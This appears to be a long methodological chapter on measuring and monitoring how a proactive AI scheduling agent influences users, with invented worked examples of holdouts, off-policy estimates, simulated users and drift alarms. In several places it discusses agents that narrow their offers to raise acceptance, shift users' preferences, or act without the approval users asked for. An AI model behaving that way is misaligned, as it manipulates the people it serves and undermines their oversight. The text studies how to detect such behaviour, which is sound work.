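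Users miss some suggestions even when the draw selects them for display. In pilot tests of HeartSteps, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket, so the researchers raised the chance of sending one from 0.4 to 0.6. The safe rule is to analyse every decision by its draw, whether or not the user saw the suggestion. Comparing only the suggestions users saw with all the withheld ones would leave moments when the user was busy or away in the withheld group but not the other. If the difference by draw is 4 points and users saw 80 per cent of the suggestions selected for display, the effect of seeing one is 4 / 0.8, or 5 points.

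Dividing by the share of suggestions that users *accepted* is riskier. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service workers access to an AI assistant. Of those workers, 17.9 per cent never used its suggestions and 6.2 per cent used them in every chat, so the researchers estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of use. Estimating the effect of use normally involves assuming that an unused suggestion changes nothing. The experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues on biased autocomplete gives reason to doubt that assumption.

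Ghost logging is less reliable when the system learns from each user. Once someone has clicked on the shoe advertisement, the platform shows it to her more often, but this does not happen to her counterpart in the control group. The two logs are then no longer comparable, though the first logged advertisement can still be used to identify comparable people. A scheduling agent that learns from acceptances will likewise plan differently for a user who has seen its suggestions for months than for one who has seen none.

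### Measuring what users have learned

To detect slow changes in users, a team needs a randomly chosen long-run holdout group that goes without the agent or one of its features. A direct comparison between this group and the agent's users combines the immediate effect of suggestions on today's choices with the effect that months of suggestions have had on the user. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two effects when it studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements.

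Their first method adds a "post-period". One group of users gets version A of the search page for several months while the other gets version B, and then both get the same version. Any difference between the groups during the post-period must come from the months before. The drawback is that the team learns nothing until the end.

The second method measures learning while the experiment is still running. Google kept one group on version B throughout. Each day it also picked a new random group from the people who normally got A and showed them B for that day only. Both groups saw B that day, but only the first was used to it, so the difference in their behaviour showed how much people had learned so far. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled there.

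*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper behind the post, found that this learning depended on the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked. People learned to ignore advertisements after poor ones. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have favoured showing more.

The post-period is easy to apply to a scheduling agent, but the daily groups need an adjustment. An agent that has served one user for six months has data on her habits that an agent used for a single day lacks, so the two groups would not be seeing the same product. On the days it compares the groups, the team could give both of them suggestions from one fixed policy that uses no personal history. Even then, people using the agent for the first time may respond to its novelty.

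### Switching the agent off

In a removal test, such as pausing the agent after six months for a random half of a waiting list, neither group receives suggestions during the post-period. No policy is running in either group, so the difference in what the agent knows about its users no longer matters.

Suppose a company randomly assigns people from its waiting list to three groups. In January, each group holds 40 per cent of its meetings in the morning. The table shows invented results for the meetings they arrange in July.

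| Group | Share of new meetings held in the morning |
|---|---|
| Never had the agent | 45% |
| Had it for six months and still has it | 75% |
| Had it for six months, now switched off | 60% |

The share would have risen by 5 points without the agent. Among people who still have the agent, it is 30 points higher than in the group that never had it. Half of that gap disappears when the suggestions stop, and the other 15 points persist. Someone who compared January with July among the agent's users alone would have attributed all 35 points to the agent.

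The team should count only newly arranged meetings, since a weekly meeting that the agent placed at 10:00 in March will still be there in July. It should also keep measuring for a couple of months. If the 60 per cent drifts back to 45, the user had a habit that wore off. If it stays at 60, she may have come to prefer mornings, or her colleagues may have planned their own weeks around her morning meetings. Asking her which times she would choose if everyone were free helps distinguish the last two explanations.

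The same design can test for loss of skill. *CauProphet* (2026) reanalyses a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students practised mathematics with an AI that could give full answers, an AI designed to give hints, or no AI. Compared with the group without AI, the full-answer group scored 13.7 points higher out of 100 in practice, and the hint group scored 36.1 points higher. Those scores are weak evidence of what the students could do alone, so all of them then took an exam without AI. The reanalysis did not adjust the exam results for practice scores, because the AI had already affected those. A team comparing how well users plan a week unaided should adjust only for things it measured before they had the agent, such as how many meetings they had.

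Dissatisfied users who leave can distort holdouts and removal tests as well as the acceptance rate, because nobody in the holdout has had the same reason to leave. At the start, the team should ask everyone for permission to keep reading their calendars for the study even if they stop using the agent. The team should then analyse each person as part of the group they were randomly assigned to.

### When one decision affects the next

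A suggestion can affect later choices. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar at lunchtime, then remembers it and goes the next day. Similarly, a user who saw Tuesday at 10:00 suggested last week may pick it this week when the agent suggests nothing. Her choice counts as unaided even though the earlier suggestion influenced it, so the measured effect of suggestions will be too small.

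To limit this carry-over, a team can withhold suggestions in blocks of, say, two weeks and ignore the first few days of each block. This gives less information, since one user then supplies 26 draws a year instead of 960. But blocks come closer to measuring the effect of a run of suggestions, while single draws measure the effect of one more suggestion on someone who is used to them.

The software should also make one draw per meeting. An agent that checks the inbox every few hours may come back to the same message several times. If it makes a new draw at each check and withholds 10 per cent of suggestions, the chance that a suggestion stays hidden through three checks is 1 in 1,000. The draw also has to apply to all the user's devices, or she may see a suggestion on her phone that was withheld on her laptop.

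Withholding advice can itself change how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, and the other received equally good advice on a randomly chosen subset. Selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable and tended to lower it among those who did not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment, which selective advice reduced for the confident participants.

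Withholding a tenth of an agent's suggestions may slightly change the acceptance rate for the rest. The effect is probably weaker for a scheduling agent, because the participants knew that the AI was advising selectively, while users of the agent cannot tell when it has withheld a suggestion. A team can check by withholding 5 per cent of suggestions from some users and 20 per cent from others, then comparing how the two groups respond to the suggestions they see.

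Decisions are also linked between colleagues. If two people who both use the agent want to meet, one agent may withhold Tuesday at 10:00 while the other proposes it. A single random draw for the whole meeting can prevent this. But a suggestion that fills one person's Tuesday also changes which times are free for everyone she works with. Measuring these wider effects requires assigning whole departments or teams to have the agent or not, which takes many more people. With ten users per team, 80 decisions per user and an invented correlation of 0.02 between decisions within a team, the inflation formula gives a factor of 17. Detecting Agent A's 5-point effect would then take about 24 teams in each group. Long-run holdouts have a similar problem when their members work with people who have the agent, because some of its influence reaches them through shared meetings and shrinks the measured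 difference between the two groups.

### Lost help and consent

Withholding a suggestion may deprive the user of help she wanted. Suppose an accepted suggestion saves two minutes, a rejected one wastes half a minute and the user accepts 80 per cent. A suggestion then saves her 1.5 minutes on average, so withholding 8 of the 80 she would see in a month loses her 12 minutes. That seems acceptable for finding out how strongly the agent influences her, but in rare cases withholding a suggestion would do much more harm than the average. The agent should always warn her that she is about to miss a flight or has promised two clients the same hour. The software must exclude such warnings before it randomly chooses which suggestions to withhold, as HeartSteps did when participants might have been driving, so the results will not apply to them.

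She may also ask the agent to suggest a time after it has withheld a suggestion. The agent should answer her, and the team should keep the case in the withheld group, because removing such cases would leave out the people who most wanted help.

Specific consent is appropriate for this experiment because it studies a person's private calendar and deliberately gives her less help, whereas companies often run A/B tests under their general terms of service. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* reports that a university ethics board approved the consent procedures for HeartSteps II, a year-long successor to the first trial, before anyone enrolled. Participants in HeartSteps II also wore the activity tracker for a week before receiving any suggestions, which provides a baseline from before the app could influence them.

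Telling the user each time a suggestion is withheld would ruin the experiment, since she would know there was a suggestion and might go looking for it. The company can instead explain the scheme once, in plain terms: the agent will withhold up to one suggestion in ten, at random, to check how much it influences her, it will never withhold urgent warnings, and she can leave the study without losing the agent. Everyone in the study should receive the same explanation, because the finance experiment does not show how much of its effect came from the withholding and how much from being told about it. People who agree to take part may be more trusting or curious than those who refuse, so the results apply most directly to people like them.

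Users need more warning before a removal test than before a single withheld suggestion, because someone who relies on the agent to catch clashes may miss an appointment when it stops. A week's notice lets them prepare, but they may use it to arrange meetings they would otherwise have left until later. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, examined a similar possibility across 432 advertising experiments, testing whether campaigns produced extra purchases or only earlier ones. The team can give the holdout group the same notice about a study period, and leave out of the comparison any meetings that either group arranged between the notice and the switch-off. It can also keep clash warnings on throughout and switch off only the proposed meeting times, whose influence it wants to measure.

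## What can logs and simulated users show without an experiment?

A team that has withheld no suggestions still has a log of what its agent offered and what users did. Off-policy evaluation uses the log of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The team can also test the new policy on simulated users before releasing it to real ones. Both approaches take fewer resources than an experiment, but the log has gaps if the agent has narrowed the range of its suggestions, and many simulated users have fixed preferences.

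### Estimating a new policy from an old log

Suppose the agent offers afternoon slots 2 per cent of the time and mornings otherwise, and the team is considering a policy that would offer each half of the time. In an invented log of 5,000 suggestions, users accepted 60 of 100 afternoons (60 per cent) and 3,430 of 4,900 mornings (70 per cent). To estimate the new policy's acceptance rate, the team must give afternoon records more weight and morning records less. The inverse-propensity formula does this:

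estimate = (1/n) Σ (new probability / old probability) × outcome.

Here n is the number of records, the outcome is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise, and the old probability is the suggestion's propensity. Each afternoon record has a weight of 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, and each morning record a weight of 0.50 / 0.98, or about 0.51. The estimate is

(25 × 60 + 0.51 × 3,430) / 5,000 = 0.65,

which is halfway between 60 and 70 per cent, as it should be for an even split. The team can use any other outcome it has recorded, such as whether the user later moved the meeting.

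The software has to log each propensity when it makes the suggestion, because the propensity is hard to reconstruct after the policy is retrained. It must also be specific to the situation. If the agent offers afternoons more often for six-person meetings than for short calls, using the overall average of 2 per cent will give the wrong weights.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If users had accepted five more afternoon suggestions, the estimate would have risen by 2.5 percentage points, whereas five more morning suggestions would have added only 0.05 points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 7.5 points. A live trial of the new policy with about 160 suggestions would give as precise an estimate as these 5,000 records.

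The table shows how the margin grows as afternoons become rarer in the log. The acceptance rates and the even split being evaluated stay the same throughout.

| Afternoons in the log | Number in 5,000 records | Weight of each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 1 | ±1.3 points |
| 25% | 1,250 | 2 | ±1.8 points |
| 10% | 500 | 5 | ±3.1 points |
| 2% | 100 | 25 | ±7.5 points |
| 0.5% | 25 | 100 | ±15 points |
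| 0% | 0 | undefined | no estimate possible |

An agent that narrows its suggestions therefore collects less of the data needed to evaluate reversing that change. If it cuts afternoons from 25 to 2 per cent of its suggestions, the team needs about 18 times as many records to evaluate an even split with the same precision. The team could use the log from before the change, but what users want may have changed since then.

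The formula produces an estimate even if the old policy never offered afternoons. In that case, all 5,000 records are mornings with a weight of 0.5. If users accepted 70 per cent of them, the estimate is 35 per cent, which is correct only if users would refuse every afternoon. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It gives 70 per cent, which is correct only if afternoons are exactly as popular as mornings. The log has no afternoon records, so it can't support either estimate. The team can detect the problem by checking that the weights average about 1. Here they average 0.5, because the old policy never made half of the offers the new one would make.

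Teams often cap large weights to reduce noise. With a cap of 10, the estimate from the log in which 2 per cent of suggestions were for afternoons falls from 65 to 47 per cent, because each accepted afternoon counts for less than half of what it should. Capping therefore makes options that the agent rarely offers look worse. Reserving a small share of suggestions for exploration is safer, because it keeps every propensity above zero and limits the size of the weights.

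### Adding a prediction

The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise by combining the log with a model that predicts outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [predicted outcome under the new policy + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)].

The first term is the model's prediction of how the new policy would do in that situation, and the second corrects it using the model's error on the suggestion the agent actually made. Suppose the model predicts that users accept 70 per cent of morning suggestions and 55 per cent of afternoon ones, which gives 62.5 per cent for an even split. The log contains 60 accepted afternoon suggestions where the model predicted 55, so the correction is 25 × 5 / 5,000, or 2.5 points, and the estimate is again 65 per cent.

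The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. The weighted errors correct a bad model on average when the propensities are right. If the predictions are right instead, the errors average out to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. A team that has logged its propensities properly benefits mainly from greater precision, and in this example the margin of error falls from 7.5 to about 4.9 points.

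The safeguard fails when the agent has never offered an afternoon time. The log then has no afternoon outcomes to correct the model's predictions, so the estimate depends entirely on a model trained only on morning offers.

### Why these estimates miss shaping

Both estimators treat each logged decision as a separate case, so they assume that past suggestions don't affect what users want later. They estimate what would happen if the new policy made the next suggestion to the users in the log.

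The invented user at first accepts 60 per cent of morning slots, but accepts 85 per cent after a month of being offered only mornings. A log from an agent that offered mornings and afternoons equally contains no such month, so the estimated acceptance rate for an all-morning policy is 60 per cent. The true rate over six months is 81 per cent. The team would miss the rise in acceptances and, more importantly, the change in the user that caused it.

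A log from an agent that has already narrowed has the opposite problem. Its users are used to mornings, so they may refuse many of the few afternoon suggestions they see. The estimate would then make a return to afternoons look worse than it would be once users had readjusted.

In principle, the team can weight whole sequences of suggestions by multiplying the ratios for each step. But if an agent offers both options equally often, only one in 1,024 sequences of ten suggestions will be all mornings, and each of those sequences would have a weight of 1,024. A month of 80 morning suggestions would almost never appear in the log. Other methods avoid this problem by modelling how the user's state changes from one step to the next, but the most important part of that state is her preferences, which the team has to infer because the log does not record them.

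### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and his co-authors train a model on past interactions to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences would change under a recommender that has not been deployed. They compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", such as the changes that would occur if the system did not interfere. Developers can also train the recommender with a penalty for causing preference shifts outside the safe range.

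In the invented removal test, a 15-point rise in morning meetings persisted after the suggestions stopped. With a successful prediction, the team would have expected this before it released the agent.

The learned model estimated simulated users' preferences well and predicted how they would respond to new recommenders. Recommenders that Carroll and his co-authors trained to stay within the safe range avoided manipulating these users and still engaged them.

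The researchers wrote the rules for how their simulated users' preferences changed, so they could check every prediction against the truth. A team with real users can't do this, and its model would also be limited by the gaps in its log. If the agent had rarely offered afternoons, the model's predictions of how people respond to months of them would only be guesses. Choosing which preference shifts count as safe also reopens the dispute over acceptable influence, because comparing users' preferences with what they would have been without the agent would flag welcome changes too.

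### What simulated users accept

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARE, a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The simulated user has a goal and must move through apps screen by screen, while the assistant observes the user's actions and can read every app directly. The user can accept or reject the assistant's proposals, or look for more information first. PARE's benchmark has 143 tasks, and each run lasts at most ten turns.

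The third response, looking for more information, helps separate a bad proposal from a badly timed one, whereas an ordinary log might record both as ignored. For instance, a user who has seen only the first line of an email cannot yet judge a proposal to schedule the meeting it mentions. Users accepted only 17.6 per cent of proposals from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. They looked for more information after 74.7 per cent and immediately rejected 6.4 per cent. Nathani and colleagues conclude that most of Gemma's proposals came too early. However, about four-fifths of the searches for information reached the turn limit before the user decided, so many of the proposals may also have been poor.

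PARE measures both whether the user accepts the help and whether her goal is met. Users accepted 63.7 per cent of proposals from another small model, Qwen 3 4B, but only 18.5 per cent of its runs succeeded. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2025, the figures were 78.2 and 42.0 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a test on 50 of the tasks, Claude's acceptance rate as an assistant was 79.8 per cent when GPT-5-mini played the user and 49.5 per cent when another copy of Claude did. Nathani and colleagues report that the ranking of assistants stayed the same across three user models. That is roughly true for acceptance but not for success, since Claude succeeded most often with GPT-5-mini as the user and Gemini 3 Flash did with Qwen. A team could use such tests to compare two versions of its agent, preferably with several user models, but it shouldn't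 treat the simulated acceptance rate as a forecast of how often real users will accept.

### Acceptance and benefit in a simulated city

Simulation can also show how often people accept suggestions that leave them worse off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates 250 travellers who each choose a leisure activity after work. A traveller's willingness to follow a recommendation depends partly on traits such as trust in platforms. Her net utility from the trip is calculated separately, as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term.

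The recommender learned from feedback for 59 simulated days, and the researchers measured the results on the sixtieth. They also ran a matched simulation without a recommender to compare each traveller's outcome with the one she would have reached by choosing for herself. A standard recommender left 43.8 per cent of travellers better off and 39.7 per cent worse off. Average net utility rose only from 0.052 to 0.089 on the model's scale.

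Randomly withholding suggestions from real users could reveal the small average gain, but not how many people gained or lost. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the suggestion, and a small average gain could mean that everyone benefits slightly or that large gains and losses nearly cancel out.

Uğurel and Yabe also tested two rules for when the recommender should withhold a recommendation. One allows a recommendation only if the traveller is likely enough to break even or better. The other allows it only if her expected regret, meaning how far the trip would fall short of her best available option, is below a limit. With the regret rule, the share of travellers left worse off fell to 31.3 per cent, while the recommender withheld recommendations on 45 per cent of occasions instead of 33 per cent. The share left worse off fell by about a fifth, although Uğurel and Yabe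 put the reduction at roughly 30 per cent in their conclusion.

Lower coverage therefore went with better outcomes in this simulation. A scheduling agent could use a similar rule, but its developers would first need to estimate what each meeting slot is worth to the user, whereas the simulation calculates its values with a formula. Even a recommender that knew each traveller's preferences perfectly left 27.8 per cent of travellers worse off, partly because it did not take traffic into account.

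### Can a simulated user change?

A simulator can reveal whether an assistant shapes its users' preferences only if those preferences can change. In PARE, each run gives the user a goal and ends within ten turns, and the researchers did not model differences in trust or personality. In the travel simulation, travellers' willingness to follow recommendations varies over time, but the net utility formula gives each traveller one set of tastes.

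*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which follows a user and her agent for 7 to 10 simulated days. It has ten scenarios, each with three types of user, ranging from one who wants to approve changes in advance to one who delegates specified actions. Fixed rules determine whether the user approves a request, based on her type, her earlier decisions and her current level of trust, and a language model is used only to write her reply.

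An agent that oversteps one day may find it harder to get the simulated user's approval the next. Fixed rules also keep the user consistent, so a change in the results is more likely to come from the agent. But the user can change only in the ways the rules allow, and Oh and colleagues leave finer changes in preferences to future work.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with 1,000 personas based on US census statistics, each with a week of activities written by GPT-4.1. The personas have a simple memory. After a series of interactions, each persona summarises which of the assistant's actions were helpful or disruptive, and the software includes this summary in later prompts, so the assistant's earlier behaviour can affect later reactions. Xuan and colleagues use the memory for continuity between sessions and do not claim that it works like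 a person's.

They also ran 500 interactions per persona with an assistant that adapted to feedback, and saw no clear drift towards excessive caution or pushiness. Their measures covered timing, understanding of preferences and perceived quality, so an assistant that offered an ever smaller range of help at well-chosen moments might still have scored well.

| Simulator | What can change in the user | How the researchers checked it |
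|---|---|---|
| PARE | What she knows about the current task | They reviewed the scenarios and compared three models as users |
| Travel simulation | Willingness to follow recommendations | They did not validate it against individual behaviour |
| Proactivity-Gym | Trust, according to fixed rules | 30 people judged written scenarios |
| Persona study | Reactions, through remembered summaries | They used time-use data, five raters and 34 participants |

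None of these checks tests whether a simulated user's preferences change over months as a real person's would.

### Checking simulations against people

The checks in the persona study mainly tested whether individual situations were plausible. Five raters judged generated examples of preferences, and 92.3 per cent of their ratings were "usable" or "borderline". The personas' schedules were less realistic, with work making up 24 per cent of activities, compared with 6.5 per cent in survey data for a similar population. In a separate test, 34 people compared the assistant's personalised and ordinary responses and preferred the personalised ones 62 per cent of the time.

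As in PARE, the scores changed with the model that played the user. With GPT-4.1, which also helped generate the training data, the assistant's decisions about when to speak matched the user's wishes 87.5 per cent of the time. With Llama-3.1-70B the figure was 40.4 per cent, yet Llama gave the assistant's interactions the highest quality ratings of the three user models tested. Xuan and colleagues therefore use simulated scores to compare methods, rather than to estimate quality for real users.

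Language models that judge an agent's behaviour can be misleading too. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and had two other language models rate how much the user would trust the agent. These ratings correlated much more strongly with how well the agent did its tasks (0.70) than with whether it took the amount of initiative the user wanted (0.23). The best-performing model, Claude Opus 5, scored 4.72 out of 5 for understandability but chose the right level of initiative in only 52.4 per cent of tasks.

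People seem to care whether an agent follows their wishes about when to ask for approval, even when its work is correct. Thirty participants read week-long records in which the agent's work was always correct, but it sometimes acted without the approval the user had asked for, or asked for approval when she had told it to go ahead. On average, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had followed her wishes stopped doing so, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to following them.

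The comparison between people and language models is indirect, because the participants read prepared records rather than the runs the models judged. It is still a good reason not to rely on a language model to notice when a capable agent begins to overstep. A team can count such cases directly by comparing each action with the user's recorded permissions. The two judges also disagreed on more basic facts, such as how often the agent put the urgent task first. Given the same runs, one judge put the figure at 31 per cent and the other at 57 per cent.

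The participants' answers also show that acceptance can be a poor measure of the quality of the work. They would have accepted correct help only 26.7 per cent of the time when it competed with their current task, but they would have accepted overnight work 97.8 per cent of the time even when it needed correcting in the morning.

Simulation is more dependable for testing a team's measures than for predicting how its users will behave. The team could write a simulated user whose liking for mornings grows by a set amount each time she accepts a morning suggestion, then check whether its measures detect the change. Because the team knows the true size of the change, it can tell when a measure misses it. The team would still need an experiment, such as a removal test, to find out how much a real user's preferences change.

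## How should a scheduling agent be monitored?

Monitoring has to begin before the agent makes its first suggestion, because without records a team cannot later reconstruct which slots the agent considered or what users chose before they had it. Developers must decide what to record with little official guidance.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) is a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities. They concluded that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage, and documented the gaps without prescribing a method.

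Monitoring can be sorted into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Drift in a scheduling agent belongs to at least two of them. Narrowing changes what the agent does, so it falls under functionality, while shaping changes the user and falls under human factors. If separate teams monitor these, one may see narrower offers and the other narrower choices, and the teams might never compare their findings.

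Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the area. The gaps they list include research on feedback loops between people and AI. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the ways users change their behaviour because they use a system.

### What to record at each decision point

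The table shows an invented log entry for the budget meeting that the office worker's colleague asked for.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Two people, 30 minutes, seven free slots | Comparing meetings of the same kind |
| Who started it | The agent, unasked | Separating proactive suggestions from steps in a requested task |
| Options considered | The seven slots, and a written reply instead | Finding out what the agent no longer offers |
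| Choice and propensity | Tuesday 10:00, 0.72 | Evaluating other policies from the log |
| Silence | None | Measuring coverage and auditing silences |
| Random draw | Show (probability 0.9) | Measuring the effect of suggestions |
| Display | On her phone for 6 seconds | Separating unseen suggestions from ignored ones |
| Response | Accepted after 1.2 seconds, unedited | Acceptance rate and signs of haste |
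| Outcome | She later moved the meeting to 11:00 | Corrections and unaided choices |
| Permission | Approved on screen | Tracing actions the agent takes without asking |
| Version | Model, instructions, settings and memory | Tracing a change to its cause |

The log needs a separate code for each reason the agent showed no suggestion. The policy may have selected no suggestion, the random draw may have withheld one, or the user may have muted the agent. Suppose the policy selected a suggestion at 80 of 200 decision points and the software withheld 8 of them. If the log used a single code for all these cases, coverage would appear to fall from 40 to 36 per cent because of the team's experiment.

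Recording propensities takes some planning when the agent is built on a language model, because an output such as "Tuesday at 10:00" does not include the alternatives or a usable probability for each. The team could have the model score the free slots and let a simple program make the final choice with known probabilities. This is more reliable than running the model 20 times on the same message and counting the answers, since a slot that never came up in 20 runs could still have a propensity of up to about 14 per cent.

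The version field has to cover the agent's memory as well as the model's name, because what the agent remembers about a user also affects what it suggests. Search Engine Journal reported that, as of 30 September, users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories. If the developers of a scheduling agent keep dated copies of its memory, they can investigate a change between January and June by replaying January's messages through both months' models, running each model with the January memory and then with the June memory. If the June memory produces narrow offers with either model, the agent narrowed them by learning about this user. If the June model produces them with either memory, the new release caused the change.

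### Which signals to read, and when

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to monitor and whether "continuous" monitoring must be literally continuous. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. For a scheduling agent, the answer depends mainly on how long each signal takes to form.

| When | Signals | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Acceptance rate, coverage, yield, muting, actions taken without approval | Everyone, by policy version and kind of meeting |
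| Monthly | Variety of offers, distance from unaided choices, effect of suggestions, later corrections, audit of silences | Groups by month of joining, including people who have left |
| Yearly | Unaided choices compared with those before the agent, results of removal tests, ability to plan without help | Randomly assigned users and the long-run holdout |

The daily readings will catch a faulty release but are poor at detecting drift. The team should take extra readings whenever it changes the model, the approval rules or the buttons, since any of these changes can alter the signals overnight.

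Grouping users by the month they joined matters most when a product is growing. Suppose 1,000 people start in January, and the average entropy of their offers falls from 1.9 to 1.4 bits by June. By then 3,000 more people have joined, and their offers still average 1.85 bits. The average for all 4,000 users is 1.74 bits, which is only 0.16 bits below the starting figure, even though the average for the January users fell by 0.5.

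The average can also change little when a small group of users is badly affected. If offers to 5 per cent of users fall from 1.9 to 0.5 bits and nothing changes for the rest, the average falls by only 0.07 bits. The team should also track the users with the narrowest offers, for example the lowest tenth. One workshop participant said that the stakes depend on who is using a system, such as children or doctors, and that developers often don't know who their users are.

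### Why a weekly check misses slow drift

Suppose the average entropy of offers is 1.9 bits in a normal week, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. The average then begins to fall by 0.02 bits a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, the readings below leave out the random variation, but the alarm limits allow for it.

A team might compare each week with the one before and raise an alarm if entropy has fallen by more than three standard deviations. Because both readings vary, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07 bits, so the limit is 0.21 bits. Entropy falls by only 0.02 bits each week, so the alarm never sounds. After a year, entropy would be 0.86 bits and the effective number of options would have fallen from 3.7 to 1.8.

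Comparing each week with the original baseline of 1.9 bits works much better. The alarm limit is now 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 bits below that baseline. The shortfall is 0.14 bits in week 7 and 0.16 bits in week 8, so the alarm sounds in week 8.

A cumulative-sum chart, which engineers use to detect small, lasting changes in a process, is faster still. It adds up the shortfalls from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (1.9 − xₜ) − 0.025), starting from S₀ = 0.

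Here xₜ is the entropy in week t. The chart subtracts an allowance of 0.025 bits each week so that small random dips do not accumulate, and the total, S, never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when S passes 0.25.

| Week | Entropy | Shortfall | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.06 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
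| 6 | 1.78 | 0.12 | 0.275 (alarm) |

Two weeks is a modest gain, but the chart helps more when drift stops early. If entropy drops to 1.85 bits and stays there, only random variation can take it below the fixed limit of 1.75, which would take 44 weeks on average. The cumulative sum would trigger an alarm after about 10 weeks.

Both methods fail if the team keeps resetting the baseline. Suppose it releases a new version every four weeks, measures each one against the last reading before that release, and restarts the cumulative sum from zero. The shortfall never exceeds 0.08 bits and the cumulative sum never exceeds 0.105, so neither alarm sounds, however long the fall continues. A workshop participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. Resetting the baseline is one way it can do harm. The team can avoid this by keeping the original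 baseline on the chart after every release and repair.

The baseline needs enough data. An average of 8 weekly readings has a standard error of about 0.018 bits, nearly as large as the allowance, while 26 readings reduce it to about 0.01. A new agent has no such history, and one that learns from the start may already be drifting while the team collects it. The team could keep a random group of users on the first policy, with learning switched off, for comparison. That group also shows the effect of holidays and busy seasons, which would otherwise look like drift.

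### How many alarms will be false?

If nothing has changed, a reading falls more than three standard deviations below the baseline about once in 741 weeks. The cumulative-sum chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks. These figures assume that weekly readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

A single chart would therefore give a false alarm every 14 to 18 years. But a team that follows 12 signals for 5 groups of users has 60 charts, so it can expect about four false alarms a year from the fixed limits, or three or four from the cumulative sums. Raising the cumulative-sum limit from 0.25 to 0.31 bits reduces the false alarms from the cumulative sums to about one a year and, in the worked example, delays detection only from week 6 to week 7.

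Separate charts for individual users would be unmanageable. With 10,000 users, the three-standard-deviation rule would give 13 or 14 false alarms every week, and one person's readings are much noisier than an average across users. An alarm on a single user's chart may be reason enough for the agent to ask her a question, but not for engineers to change the product.

A team can also calculate its signals from half of the users and check the other half only after an alarm. If the second check has a 5 per cent chance of confirming a change that isn't there, it removes 19 out of 20 false alarms caused by chance. It doesn't reliably remove false alarms caused by something that affects both halves, such as an August holiday. Signals from half of the users are also noisier, so real drift takes longer to detect.

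### From an alarm to a response

Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that teams often have no plan for handling the anomalies they detect. For a scheduling agent, the combination of signals usually suggests where to start.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance up, coverage down | The agent has dropped suggestions that users often refuse | Audit the silences for each kind of meeting and restore the suggestions worth making |
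| Acceptance steady, offers less varied, unaided choices still varied | Narrowing | Explore more, or show two slots side by side |
| Offers and unaided choices both less varied, with no change in the holdout | Shaping | Ask the users and run a removal test |
| Effect of suggestions growing, more reversals | Worse suggestions that users accept without much thought | Roll back the latest version |
| Effect of suggestions shrinking, acceptance steady | The agent has learned users' habits, or users have adopted the agent's | Compare unaided choices with the holdout's |
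| Faster approvals, more corrections | Users have stopped reading the requests | Ask less often about harmless actions |
| Acceptance up, fewer active users | Dissatisfied users have left | Recalculate for everyone who joined in the same month |
| Acceptance down, coverage up, corrections steady | The agent is attempting harder meetings | Leave it alone and keep watching |
| Several signals jump on the same day | A release, a new button or a logging fault | Check the version record |

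In an invented example of the fourth row, the effect of suggestions on users' choices grows from 20 to 35 percentage points after a release. Before the release, users moved 10 per cent of meetings whether or not they had seen a suggestion. Now they move 18 per cent when they have seen one and still 10 per cent when the software withheld it. The new version is changing more decisions, and users regret the result more often.

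The team could restore the old version for a random half of users first. If reversals return to 10 per cent only in that half, the release was the cause. When the harm is serious, it is better to roll everyone back at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, even though this gives weaker evidence about the cause.

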